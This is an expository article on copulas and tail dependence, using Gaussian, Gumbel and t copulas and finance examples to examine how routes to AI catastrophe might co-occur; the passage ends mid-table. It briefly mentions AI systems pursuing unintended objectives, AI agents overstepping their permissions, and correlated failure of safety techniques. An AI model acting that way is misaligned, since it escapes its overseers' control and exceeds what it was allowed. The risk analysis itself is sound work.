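# Tail dependence, the Gaussian copula failure and the joint risk of AI catastrophe

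## Separate and joint probabilities of AI catastrophe

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide it into routes, or ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe. For example, a system might pursue aims that nobody meant it to have, or a terrorist might get an obedient system to help with a weapon. Forecasters can try to estimate the probability of each route, but they also need to know how the routes depend on one another, because that determines how often several catastrophes occur together and affects the chance of having any at all. The dependence may be weak in ordinary conditions and strong in extreme ones, a pattern that statisticians study as tail dependence. Banks and investors faced a version of this problem when they priced mortgage debt before 2008.

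### The routes

Researchers have no agreed list of AI risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from wide deployment across the economy and society). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects other schemes, including one with malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and another with misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

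For most purposes here, it is enough to consider four routes to AI catastrophe. In misalignment, an AI system acts on objectives that differ from what its designers intended, and nobody manages to contain it. In misuse, the system follows the instructions of a user who intends harm. AI-driven conflict could start when automation leaves commanders less time to verify a warning before responding. Infrastructure failure becomes catastrophic if electricity, communications, finance and health care come to rely on the same automated components and then fail widely or for a long time.

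These descriptions follow *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which treats the routes as overlapping. For example, competition between developers may weaken safeguards, a badly run organisation may give a system too much access, and a person bent on misuse may use a system that acts autonomously. The paper therefore does not assume that the routes are mutually exclusive or independent. It gives no combined probability because that would require an explicit treatment of overlap and dependence, which it does not attempt.

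*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* argues that people who work on existential risk typically treat the hazards "quasi-independently", and on that view it makes sense to ask which single hazard is the biggest.

The evidence is uneven too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that misuse, threats to the integrity of information and risks to critical systems are already more pronounced, both in what models can do and in actual incidents. Bengio and colleagues note that for risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Some of the separate probabilities are therefore shaky even before anyone tries to combine them. There is also no record of AI catastrophes from which to count how often two coincide.

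### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of whether other events happen. The joint probability of two or more events is the probability that they all happen. The conditional probability of one event given another is the probability that the first happens if the second has happened. It equals their joint probability divided by the marginal probability of the second. Suppose the probability of a misuse catastrophe is 10%, and the probability of both a misuse catastrophe and a misalignment catastrophe is 4%. Then the conditional probability of a misalignment catastrophe given a misuse catastrophe is 4/10, or 40%.

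Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Their joint probability is the product of their marginal probabilities if and only if they are independent.

Correlation measures how far two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It may seem odd to speak of the correlation of two events that either happen or do not, but there is a simple way to do it. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a guide for risk analysts, take it from earlier work by Lucas: score each event 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and compute the ordinary correlation of the scores. With marginal probabilities p and q, this comes to

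r = (P(both) − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

For two events of this kind, a correlation of zero means independence, and a positive one means that they happen together more often than independence would have it. Once p and q are given, r fixes the joint probability completely. (Things are much less simple for quantities that vary by degree, which turns out to matter.)

The separate and joint probabilities must all refer to the same events over the same period. A probability of catastrophic misuse by 2035 cannot usefully be combined with a probability of catastrophic misalignment by 2100. Estimates are also hard to combine if one forecaster counts a disaster as misuse and another counts the same disaster as misalignment.

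### Two routes at 10% each

Take misalignment and misuse, and give each a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period. The figures are for arithmetic only and are nobody's estimate. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For the probability of at least one, add the marginals and subtract the joint probability, because the sum counts the double catastrophe twice:

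P(at least one) = p + q − P(both) = 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%.

Now drop independence and suppose that the forecaster knows nothing whatever about how the routes are related. The answers still have limits. Both events cannot happen more often than the rarer of them does, so P(both) is at most min(p, q). The probability of at least one cannot exceed 100%, so by the equation above P(both) is at least p + q − 1, and of course it is never below zero. Together:

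max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

If two routes to catastrophe each have a 10% probability, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the probability of at least one anywhere from 10% to 20%. According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole had the limits for "both" in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that they cannot be narrowed without information about how the events depend on each other.

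Knowing just the direction of the dependence narrows the ranges a little. If the routes are either independent or positively dependent, the probability of both catastrophes is between 1% and 10%, and the probability of at least one is between 10% and 19%. That assumption could be wrong, because a disaster from misuse might frighten governments into halting AI development, which would make a misalignment catastrophe less likely.

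| Relation between the two routes | Both | At least one | Misuse, given misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Correlation 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% | 19% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 55% |
| They always coincide | 10% | 10% | 100% |

With the marginal probabilities fixed, stronger positive dependence makes it more likely that both catastrophes happen and less likely that at least one does. For example, 1,000 possible futures might include 100 with a misalignment catastrophe and 100 with a misuse catastrophe. If the two are independent, 10 futures contain both, 190 contain at least one, and 810 contain neither. If they always coincide, 100 futures contain both and 900 contain neither. Both cases have 200 catastrophes in total, but in the second they are concentrated in fewer futures.

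Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the probability of both events, but it changes the probability of at least one by less than a percentage point.

Correlations can also mislead when the marginal probabilities differ. If misalignment has a probability of 10% and misuse only 1%, their largest possible correlation is about 0.3. At that correlation, misuse never leads to catastrophe unless misalignment does too, so a number that usually suggests a fairly weak relationship here represents the strongest possible positive dependence. Ferson and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities of 29% and 22%, where the correlation can only range from −0.339 to 0.831, and putting −1 into the formula produces a negative probability.

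The relevant column depends on whether civilisation could recover from a catastrophe. If any single one would be final, only the "at least one" column matters, and positive dependence between the routes lowers that probability. If civilisation could recover from one but not from two at the same time, the probability of both matters, and it can be ten times what independence implies. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the second case, in which disturbances that would be manageable separately do more damage when they coincide and wear down the capacity to respond. They do not claim that this is more likely than a single direct catastrophe. They also point out that if losses are additive, the expected total is the sum of the separate expected losses, however dependent they are. For given marginals, dependence therefore changes the expected loss only if two catastrophes together cause a larger or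 smaller loss than the sum of the two.

A system with several safeguards, each sufficient by itself, fails only if all of them fail, so its probability of failure is the joint probability that they all do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques fail in exactly the same conditions, it is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. Dependence among safeguards therefore raises the marginal probability of the route they guard against, while dependence among routes, given those marginals, lowers the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe. Both kinds of dependence can be present at once.

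The phrase "with the marginals fixed" matters because the condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 10% and, studying misuse in isolation, puts the chance of catastrophic misuse at 10% too. The forecaster then realises that a misalignment catastrophe would disrupt institutions so badly that the chance of catastrophic misuse would jump to 50%. The probability of both is now 10% × 50%, or 5%. The marginal probability of misuse also rises to 14%, because it is 10% in the nine-tenths of cases without a misalignment catastrophe and 50% in the other tenth. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 10 + 14 − 5 = 19%, the same as under independence. Using the original 10% for misuse would wrongly give 10 + 10 − 5 = 15%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that where one failure affects another, analysts must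 assess the losses from each within the interacting system and cannot carry over figures from isolated scenarios.

### Correlation in ordinary and extreme conditions

Even if one number settles the joint probability of two events, forecasters can misestimate it because the dependence between the events may change with conditions. Ferson and colleagues observe that engineered components designed to work independently may stop doing so in an abnormal environment such as a fire.

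A hypothetical case with two pumps shows the size of the effect. Each pump breaks down independently on one day in 100, and on one day in 10,000 a fire disables both. On days without a fire, both fail with probability 1 in 10,000. The fire adds another 1 in 10,000, so it doubles the chance of losing both pumps on a given day. Yet a ten-year maintenance log has about a 70% chance of containing no fire, and an engineer could not detect the dependence from such a log because the pumps were independent on every day recorded. Even with fires included, the true correlation is only about 0.01. Most analysts would round it to zero and so estimate the chance of losing both pumps at about half its true value.

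The difficulty gets worse with quantities that vary by degree, such as the size of a loss or the severity of an incident, because a correlation no longer determines the joint probabilities. It averages over the whole range of outcomes, most of them unremarkable, so many patterns of dependence can have the same correlation, and extremes occur together in only some of them. Ferson and colleagues call it a myth that analysts can safely ignore small correlations, because dependence can radically change the risk of extreme outcomes even when the correlation is zero.

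AI catastrophes have not happened, so anyone estimating the dependence between them has only data from ordinary conditions, on lesser failures such as jailbreaks, outages and AI agents that overstep their permissions. These failures might look unrelated but share a cause that matters only under strain. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) suggests a possible common cause. Many applications in different fields now run on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, so safety failures in those applications may be correlated even if they seem unrelated. This is a reason to look for dependence, but it doesn't show how strong the dependence would be in a crisis, or whether it would extend from one route to catastrophe to another.

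The best-documented attempt to estimate extreme joint outcomes from ordinary data comes from finance. Firms that dealt in pools of mortgage debt needed to know the probability that many borrowers would default together, but their data came mostly from years when that had not happened. Securities backed by these pools later lost enormous sums, although economists still dispute how much of the loss was due to how the models handled dependence. The corresponding question for AI is whether misalignment, misuse, conflict and infrastructure failure would tend to occur together in extreme conditions, even though they can look like separate problems in ordinary ones, and if so, how much that should change an estimate of total risk.

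## Copulas and dependence in the extremes

A copula is the function that joins the separate probability distributions of several variables into one joint distribution. It therefore contains all the dependence between the variables, including their dependence in the extremes, which a correlation does not determine.

### Sklar's theorem

Suppose an insurer pays storm claims X and flood claims Y in a year. The distribution function of X is F(x) = P(X ≤ x), the probability that X is at most x. Y has distribution function G, defined the same way, and the pair has the joint distribution function H(x, y) = P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y).

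To isolate the dependence, replace each value by its percentile. If $3 million of storm claims is worse than 95% of the years that could occur, then F($3 million) = 0.95. Write U for F(X), the percentile of whatever X turns out to be, and V for G(Y). As long as F is continuous, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is below 0.3, for example, exactly when X is below its own 30th percentile, which happens 30% of the time. The same holds for V. Percentiles therefore contain no trace of the units, the averages or the shapes of the two distributions, and the only thing left to describe is how U and V go together. Their copula is

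C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u and V ≤ v).

*Correlation and Dependence* (Privault, 2026), a chapter of lecture notes on financial risk, gives three examples of copulas. If U and V are independent, C(u, v) = uv. If they are always equal, C(u, v) = min(u, v). If V is always 1 − U, so that the worst storm year is the mildest flood year, C(u, v) = max(0, u + v − 1). The last two expressions are the limits Fréchet proved for the joint probability of two events, and every copula of two variables lies between them.

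Abe Sklar published the central theorem in 1959. It has two directions:

- For any joint distribution function H with marginals F and G, there is a copula C such that H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)).
- For any copula C and any marginals F and G, the function C(F(x), G(y)) is a joint distribution function, and its marginals are F and G.

Both directions hold for any number of variables. Sklar's original paper gave no proofs, according to a review that Privault quotes, but the proof is short when the marginals are continuous and strictly increasing. X is at most x exactly when its percentile U is at most F(x), and Y is at most y exactly when its percentile V is at most G(y). So H(x, y) is the probability that U ≤ F(x) and V ≤ G(y), which is C(F(x), G(y)) by the definition of C. The other direction follows from the method that simulation software uses, which is to draw a pair of percentiles (U, V) from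 the copula and look up the storm claims at percentile U and the flood claims at percentile V. The resulting pair has the chosen marginals and the chosen dependence.

In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, a paper for actuaries about the models behind credit derivatives, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) state that the copula is unique if the marginals are continuous. If a marginal has jumps, the joint distribution determines the copula only at the values that F and G take, so many copulas fit the same joint distribution of events that either happen or do not.

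The theorem lets an analyst work on the marginals and the dependence separately. An insurer with decades of storm claims and decades of flood claims, but few years in which both were severe, can keep its two well-supported marginals and try several copulas with them. The copula also stays the same if the insurer switches to another currency or takes logarithms, because neither changes the ranking of years. Taking logarithms can change the correlation, however. If the logarithms of X and Y are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, X and Y have a correlation of only about 0.38.

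However, analysts who see only the percentiles may get a different impression of the data. *Copulas: Tales and Facts*, a critical look at the popularity of copulas, points out that a series of uncorrelated values can become a series of highly correlated percentiles. Some measures of extremal dependence also make sense for variables with no upper bound but not for percentiles, which cannot exceed 1.

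### The pitfalls of correlation

*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2002) gave risk managers the standard warning about correlation. Correlation is a natural measure of dependence for variables with a joint normal distribution, and more generally for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, but many losses do not follow such distributions. The paper had circulated as a report since 1998, and David Li, who would soon apply copulas to pools of loans, heard Embrechts talk about it in New York in 1999.

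One problem with correlation is that the marginals limit its possible values, as they do for events with unequal probabilities, and the limits can be far tighter for skewed losses. If the logarithms of X and Y are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the correlation between X and Y can only range from about −0.01 to about 0.16. It reaches the maximum when Y is a strictly increasing function of X, so that each determines the other completely.

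More importantly here, a correlation does not determine the joint extremes, even when the marginals are known. Donnelly and Embrechts demonstrate this with two copulas.

The Gaussian copula is the copula of the multivariate normal distribution. For two variables it is

C(u, v) = Φρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)),

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable, Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile back into a normal value, and Φρ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. With more variables, the table of pairwise correlations fixes everything.

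The Gumbel copula has a single parameter θ, which is at least 1:

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)).

At θ = 1 this reduces to uv, or independence, and the dependence gets stronger as θ rises.

Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 points from each copula, with standard normal marginals. They set the Gaussian copula's ρ to 0.7 and the Gumbel copula's θ to 2, which makes the correlation about 0.7 in both samples. Kendall's rank correlation is also about the same in both, at 0.5. (This is the probability that X and Y move in the same direction between two independent draws of the pair, minus the probability that they move in opposite directions.) So these two common measures of dependence don't distinguish the samples. But when plotted, the Gaussian points form an ellipse and the Gumbel points form a teardrop.

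| Region | Gaussian, simulated | Gumbel, simulated | Gaussian, expected | Gumbel, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both above 2 | 43 | 70 | 37 | 67 |
| X and Y both above 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

Luck alone could easily produce counts of 1 and 5, but the expected counts, calculated from the two formulas, show that the difference is real and widens further out. If X is above 2, the chance that Y is also above 2 is 32% with the Gaussian copula and 59% with the Gumbel. At a threshold of 3, the Gaussian figure falls to 17% while the Gumbel figure is still 59%.

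### The tail dependence coefficients

The tail dependence coefficient is the value that such a conditional probability approaches as the threshold becomes more extreme. There is one for each end of the distribution:

upper: λU = limit, as u → 1, of P(V > u | U > u)

lower: λL = limit, as u → 0, of P(V ≤ u | U ≤ u).

Because these definitions use percentiles, they depend on the copula alone. In terms of C,

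λU = lim (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u) and λL = lim C(u, u) / u.

Each coefficient lies between 0 and 1. If it is zero, statisticians call the variables asymptotically independent in that tail.

For the Gumbel copula the limit is easy to find. Setting v = u in the formula gives C(u, u) = u^a, where a = 2^(1/θ). Let p = 1 − u be the size of the tail. When p is small, u^a is approximately 1 − ap, so the top of the fraction is about 1 − 2(1 − p) + 1 − ap = (2 − a)p. Dividing by p leaves

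λU = 2 − 2^(1/θ).

With θ = 2, the upper tail dependence coefficient is 0.586, which explains why the Gumbel figure stayed at 59%. In the lower tail, C(u, u)/u = u^(a − 1), which goes to zero as u does for any finite θ. Under the Gumbel copula, very high values therefore tend to occur together, while very low values are asymptotically independent.

Two variables can have tail dependence at one extreme and none at the other, so it matters which tail contains the bad outcomes. Suppose one kind of shock destroys a first machine, another kind destroys a second, and a third kind destroys both, and all three arrive at the same constant rate. If the first machine fails almost immediately, the cause was equally likely to be its own shock or the shared one, so there is a 50% chance that the second machine failed at the same moment. The lower coefficient of the machines' lifetimes is therefore 0.5.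 If each machine has probability p of outlasting some very long period, the probability that both do is p^(3/2). *Asymptotic independence in more than two dimensions* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2025) derives this exponent for a general version of the model, the Marshall–Olkin copula with equal rates. Given that one machine lasts that long, the chance that the other does is √p, which tends to zero as the period grows, so the upper coefficient is 0.

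For the Gaussian copula both coefficients are zero at any correlation below 1. Masaaki Sibuya proved this in 1960. The reason is not hard to follow. Take standard normal X and Y with correlation ρ, and suppose X equals some large value x. Y is then normal with mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To reach x it has to exceed its mean by (1 − ρ)x, which in standard deviations is

x × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

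At a correlation of 0.5, the required distance is 0.58x. This distance grows with x while the spread of Y around its mean stays the same, so the probability of covering it falls to zero. A higher correlation shortens the distance but doesn't stop it growing. The coefficient conditions on X being at least x, not exactly x. For a symmetric pair like this, that makes it twice the limit of this probability, so it is also zero.

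### The t copula

The Student t distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, which get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. The copula of its multivariate version does have tail dependence. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) starts from the multivariate t distribution's representation as a mixture of normal distributions, which also gives the simplest explanation of how the copula works.

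Draw two standard normal variables Z₁ and Z₂ with correlation ρ. Then draw a positive random number S, independently of both, and multiply each variable by it:

X = S × Z₁, Y = S × Z₂.

X and Y share the same scale S = √(ν/W), where W is the sum of ν squared standard normal draws. If ν is 4, the scale is at least 2 in about 9% of draws and at least 5 in about 0.3%. In one of those rare draws, ordinary values of Z₁ and Z₂ both become extreme values of X and Y. So when X is extreme, S was probably large, which makes an extreme Y more likely too. As ν increases, S settles near 1 and the t copula approaches the Gaussian.

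The same calculation as before shows why the coefficient is no longer zero. If X equals a large x, Y still has to make up a distance of (1 − ρ)x. But a large x also suggests a large scale, so the spread of Y now grows in proportion to x. The distance measured against the spread settles at a fixed number, and the coefficient is

λ = 2 × tν+1(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where tν+1 is the distribution function of a t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5 the expression in the outer brackets is −1.29. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below that with probability 0.127, and doubling gives a coefficient of about 0.25. The upper and lower coefficients are equal.

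With zero correlation and the same 4 degrees of freedom, the coefficient is about 0.08, so uncorrelated variables can still be extreme together. The shared scale affects the sizes of X and Y but not their signs, which are unrelated when ρ = 0. If X is extremely high, Y has roughly an 8% chance of being extremely high and the same chance of being extremely low. These two cases cancel in the correlation. Even at ρ = −0.5, the coefficient is slightly above 0.01.

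The degrees of freedom matter about as much as the correlation. A t copula with correlation 0.5 and 10 degrees of freedom has a tail dependence coefficient of about 0.08, roughly the same as a t copula with zero correlation and 4 degrees of freedom.

One shared scale is a strong assumption when there are many variables, because every pair has the same degrees of freedom ν and the copula makes joint highs as likely as joint lows. Demarta and McNeil's grouped t copula relaxes this by giving different groups of variables different degrees of freedom, and their skewed t copula allows the two tails to differ.

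### Asymptotic independence at finite thresholds

A coefficient of zero describes only the limit, and dependence may still be strong at any threshold short of it. Donnelly and Embrechts come close to equating a zero coefficient with independent extremes when they write that, far enough into the Gaussian tail, "extreme events appear to occur independently". The table gives the probability, calculated from each copula, that Y is in its worst p of outcomes if X is in its worst p. Both t copulas have 4 degrees of freedom.

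| Size of the tail, p | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | t, ρ = 0.5 | t, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% | 13% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 8% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 25% | 8% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% | 8% |

The Gaussian figures fall towards zero, but much more slowly than the figures for independence. At the 5% threshold, a joint extreme is about five times as likely as under independence. It is 13 times as likely at 1%, 54 times at 0.1%, and about 4,500 times at one in a million. By this measure, the Gaussian copula moves further from independence as the threshold becomes more extreme, even though its tail dependence coefficient is zero.

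If the true dependence is closer to a t copula, the Gaussian copula understates how far dependence persists into the extremes. At the 5% threshold, a t copula with the same correlation makes a joint extreme 1.4 times as likely as the Gaussian does, a difference that might be lost in the uncertainty about ρ. The factor rises to about 2 at the 1% threshold and nearly 5 at 0.1%. Donnelly and Embrechts reject the suggestion that asymptotic independence matters only in theory, and these figures support them, at least for rare enough events.

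The uncorrelated t copula has fewer joint extremes than the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 at the 1% threshold, but more at 0.1%. Which pair is more dangerous therefore depends on how rare the event is, and an analyst who knew only the two correlations would pick the wrong pair for the rarest events.

An analyst can partly make up for the wrong copula by raising the correlation. At the 1% threshold, a Gaussian copula with ρ at about 0.72 matches the t copula's 29%. The same correction is too small at the 0.1% threshold, where the Gaussian copula gives 18% and the t copula gives 26%. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model that underestimated joint losses had the wrong copula or just too low a correlation.

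Since zero covers such a range of cases, statisticians also measure how fast the dependence fades. Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn proposed the usual measure in 1996. In many models, the probability that both variables are in their worst p is approximately

p^(1/η) × a factor that varies more slowly than any power of p,

with η between ½ and 1 for variables that are independent or positively dependent. Dividing by p gives the conditional probability, which therefore shrinks roughly like p^(1/η − 1). Under independence η is ½ and the conditional probability shrinks as fast as p itself. Tail dependence requires η = 1, with a slowly varying factor that doesn't fade to zero. (Confusingly, Ledford and Tawn's η goes by the name "coefficient of tail dependence", almost the same name as λ.)

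For the Gaussian copula, Das and Fasen-Hartmann give the exponent 1/η as 2/(1 + ρ), so η = (1 + ρ)/2. At a correlation of 0.5, η is 0.75 and the conditional probability shrinks roughly with the cube root of p, so making p ten times smaller divides it by about 2.2. The actual drop from 13% to 5% is slightly larger because of the slowly varying factor. At a correlation of 0.9, η is 0.95, and the same step divides the conditional probability by only about 1.1, before accounting for the slowly varying factor. In practice, it would be very difficult to distinguish such a pair, whose λ is zero, from one with tail dependence, whose λ is positive.

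### More than two variables

Most work on asymptotic independence concerns pairs of variables. Researchers commonly call a set of three or more asymptotically independent if every pair in it is, but Das and Fasen-Hartmann show that checking only pairs can miss a great deal of the dependence in the extremes.

Their simplest example starts with two independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The third number is the smaller of the two. The three numbers are then assigned at random to variables A, B and C. If any two of the variables are above some threshold, the remaining one must be as well, because the third number is above the threshold exactly when both of the original numbers are.

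Suppose each variable exceeds the threshold 1% of the time. Both variables in any given pair exceed it about 2.2 times in 10,000, about twice the rate expected under independence. The tail dependence coefficient of every pair is zero, and an analyst who looked only at pairs would find little to worry about. But all three variables exceed the threshold together just as often, which is about 220 times the one-in-a-million rate expected under independence.

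Das and Fasen-Hartmann therefore define a stricter condition, mutual asymptotic independence. For any subset of the variables, the probability that all of them are extreme must become negligible relative to the probability that all but one are, whichever one is left out. The example above fails this condition because whenever two of its variables are extreme, the third is too.

Gaussian copulas can fail it too, which is perhaps surprising given how they behave in pairs. Let A and B have correlation ρ, and let C have correlation √2 × ρ with each of them. If A and B both equal a large value t, the expected value of C is

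t × 2√2ρ/(1 + ρ),

which is greater than t once ρ is above about 0.55. At ρ = 0.6, for instance, C has a correlation of 0.85 with A and with B, and its expected value is 1.06t. The further out t is, the more certain it becomes that C exceeds t as well. An extreme A alone does not have this effect, since the expected value of C is then only 0.85t. C behaves like the load on a hospital that serves two towns. An outbreak in one town may leave it coping, and simultaneous outbreaks in both will overwhelm it.

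Variables with a Gaussian copula are mutually asymptotically independent if and only if, for every subset of them, each row of the inverse of that subset's correlation matrix has a positive sum. In the example with A, B and C, this holds exactly when ρ is below 0.55.

Das and Fasen-Hartmann also define cases in between, calling a set of variables k-wise asymptotically independent if every group of k variables meets the stricter condition. If that holds for k but not for k + 1, then some combination of k extreme variables can make another variable extreme too, but no smaller combination can. They prove that for any k from 2 to one less than the number of variables, some Gaussian copula behaves this way. A low k means stronger dependence, because fewer extremes are enough to set off another. They warn that analysts who apply the wrong notion of asymptotic independence to a financial system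 may overestimate or underestimate its risk.

There is seldom enough data to tell which of these patterns applies. In 1,000 observations of a pair, X is in its worst 1% about ten times. With a correlation of 0.5, the Gaussian copula predicts that Y is also in its worst 1% in 1.3 of those ten cases, and the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom predicts 2.9. An analyst who counted two could not reliably choose between them, and joint extremes of three variables are usually rarer still. The analyst then has to choose a copula based largely on knowledge of what causes the extremes, such as whether something like the shared scale S acts on all the variables at once.

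## Why risks that look unrelated can fail together in a crisis

A copula describes how often extremes occur together but not why, so two pairs of risks can have the same copula for different reasons. Preventing a joint failure requires knowing its cause. Most cases have one of four causes. One shock may cause several failures at once, or a rare state of the world may raise every risk. One failure may make the next more likely. Several risks may also depend on the same defence, which can handle one demand but not several at once. Data from calm periods may contain no sign of any of these causes.

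### Common shocks and bad states

In the Marshall–Olkin model of separate and shared shocks, suppose that each system's own shock arrives once in 20 years on average, and the shock that destroys every system once in 200 years. If one of two systems fails today, the chance that the shared shock did it, and so destroyed the other system too, is

(1/200) / (1/20 + 1/200) = 1/11,

or about 9%. If the systems were independent, the chance of the second failing on the same day would be about 0.015%.

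With ten such systems, the model predicts failures one at a time or all ten together, and hardly ever three or four on the same day. *Models for Default Correlation* (2007), a set of lecture slides on credit risk, includes a version for borrowers and says that its timing of defaults is unrealistic. Borrowers with the same trouble seldom default on the same day.

A 20-year record has a 90% chance of containing no shared shock, so the dependence may not show up in it, just as it didn't in the maintenance log of the two pumps. Measuring more often doesn't help, because all the information about the shared shock is in the shocks themselves. Twenty years without a shared shock rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above about 15% a year, 30 times the true rate.

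Recessions and wars act more slowly. They don't strike everything at the same moment, but each risk stays higher for as long as the bad state lasts. Suppose one year in 50 is bad, and five risks each have a 1% chance of failure in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in a bad one. Within any one year, ordinary or bad, the five are independent. Over all years, each has a marginal probability of

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%,

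and the probability that a given pair both fail in the same year is

0.98 × 1% × 1% + 0.02 × 30% × 30% = 0.19%.

This is 7.6 times the figure for independent risks with the same marginals. Three or more of the five fail in about one year in 300, compared with one in 26,000 under independence. In a bad state, unlike in a common shock, usually only some of the five fail, and the failures can be months apart.

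A 30-year record has a 55% chance of containing no bad year. From such a record, an analyst would estimate each risk's marginal probability at about 1%, find no dependence, and put the chance of a given pair failing together at 0.01%. That is 19 times too low: missing the dependence accounts for a factor of 7.6, and underestimating the marginal probabilities accounts for the other 2.5. Data from bad years alone would show no correlation either, because the risks are also independent within those years. The dependence shows up only in a record that includes both kinds of year.

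A bad state can also make outcomes more variable without making them worse on average, as the shared scale of the t copula does.

Common shocks and bad states are both common factors, which are conditions that affect several risks at once, as national house prices affected mortgage debt. A common factor can cause two failures without either failure causing the other.

### Contagion

In contagion, one failure makes another more likely. Suppose each of two firms has a 1% chance a year of failing for reasons of its own, and a firm that fails has a 20% chance of bringing down the other. Each firm's marginal probability of failure rises to about 1.2%. The probability that both fail is 0.41%, about 28 times what it would be if firms with the same marginal probabilities failed independently.

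Suppose each failure in a large group triggers R further failures on average. If R is below 1, a single initial failure leads to about 1/(1 − R) failures in all, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Once R is above 1, one failure can spread through much of the group. Modestly stronger links can therefore turn a few failures into widespread failure, and the strengthening may go unnoticed because such links have no effect until something fails. For the two firms above, 50 years of data would contain about one year with any failure, which is far too little to estimate the 20%.

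*No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 1999), a study of stock market crashes, reviews several forms that contagion between countries can take. A devaluation makes one country's exports cheaper, which hurts its competitors. A government that abandons a fixed exchange rate makes it politically easier for others to do the same. A crisis may also remind investors of earlier crises and make them expect defaults elsewhere. Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz, whose work the paper cites, found that a speculative attack on one currency in the European exchange rate system raised the probability of attacks on others, mainly through trade.

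Data on which firms failed cannot distinguish contagion from a common shock. If each firm has a 0.80% chance a year of its own shock and the two have a 0.40% chance of a shared one, the probabilities of no failure, one failure and two failures all match the contagion example. But if a regulator makes the first firm perfectly safe, the second firm's chance of failure drops from 1.2% to 1% under contagion, because nothing can spread to it, and stays at 1.2% under a common shock. The benefit of protecting one firm can therefore differ even when the copula is the same. Timing can sometimes distinguish the two cases, since contagion needs a first failure and usually some delay before the second.

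### A shared defence

Suppose ten towns share a rescue service that can handle two emergencies a week. Each town independently has a 5% chance of an emergency in any week, and if three or more towns call, the service breaks down and helps none of them. This happens in 1.2% of weeks. Every breakdown leaves at least three towns without help at once, even though their emergencies are independent. If each town's chance of an emergency doubles to 10%, the service breaks down in 7% of weeks, about six times as often.

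In a calm period, such a service records no failures, whether it had plenty of spare capacity or was one call away from breaking down. A log of the calls would be more informative even then, because it would show two emergencies, enough to put the service at its limit, in about 7.5% of weeks. Someone who recorded the demands as well as the failures could estimate the risk before the first breakdown.

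A shared defence produces a form of contagion, because an emergency in one town can stop another from getting help, but only once the shared capacity is used up. The money available to investors plays a similar role in markets. In a model by Valdés that Forbes and Rigobon describe, a crisis in one country leaves investors short of cash, so they sell assets in countries the crisis had not touched.

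### Evidence from stock and bond markets

Financial markets have better data on joint extremes than most fields, because exchanges record prices every day and large falls are common enough to count. Researchers can use these data to test whether markets move together more in extreme conditions than their ordinary correlation implies.

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, paired the American stock market with the British, French, German and Japanese markets. They used monthly returns (percentage gains or losses) from January 1959 to December 1996, 456 months in all. For each pair they set a threshold in each market and fitted a model to the returns beyond it, with a logistic function for the dependence that amounts to the Gumbel copula. The parameter θ of that copula gives the correlation of the extremes as 1 − 1/θ². They then simulated a joint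 normal distribution with the same averages and ordinary correlation and estimated the same quantity from it. The results for the United States and the United Kingdom, whose ordinary correlation was 0.52, are:

| Distance of threshold from average return | Falls | Rises | Joint normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 3 points | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
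| 8 points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

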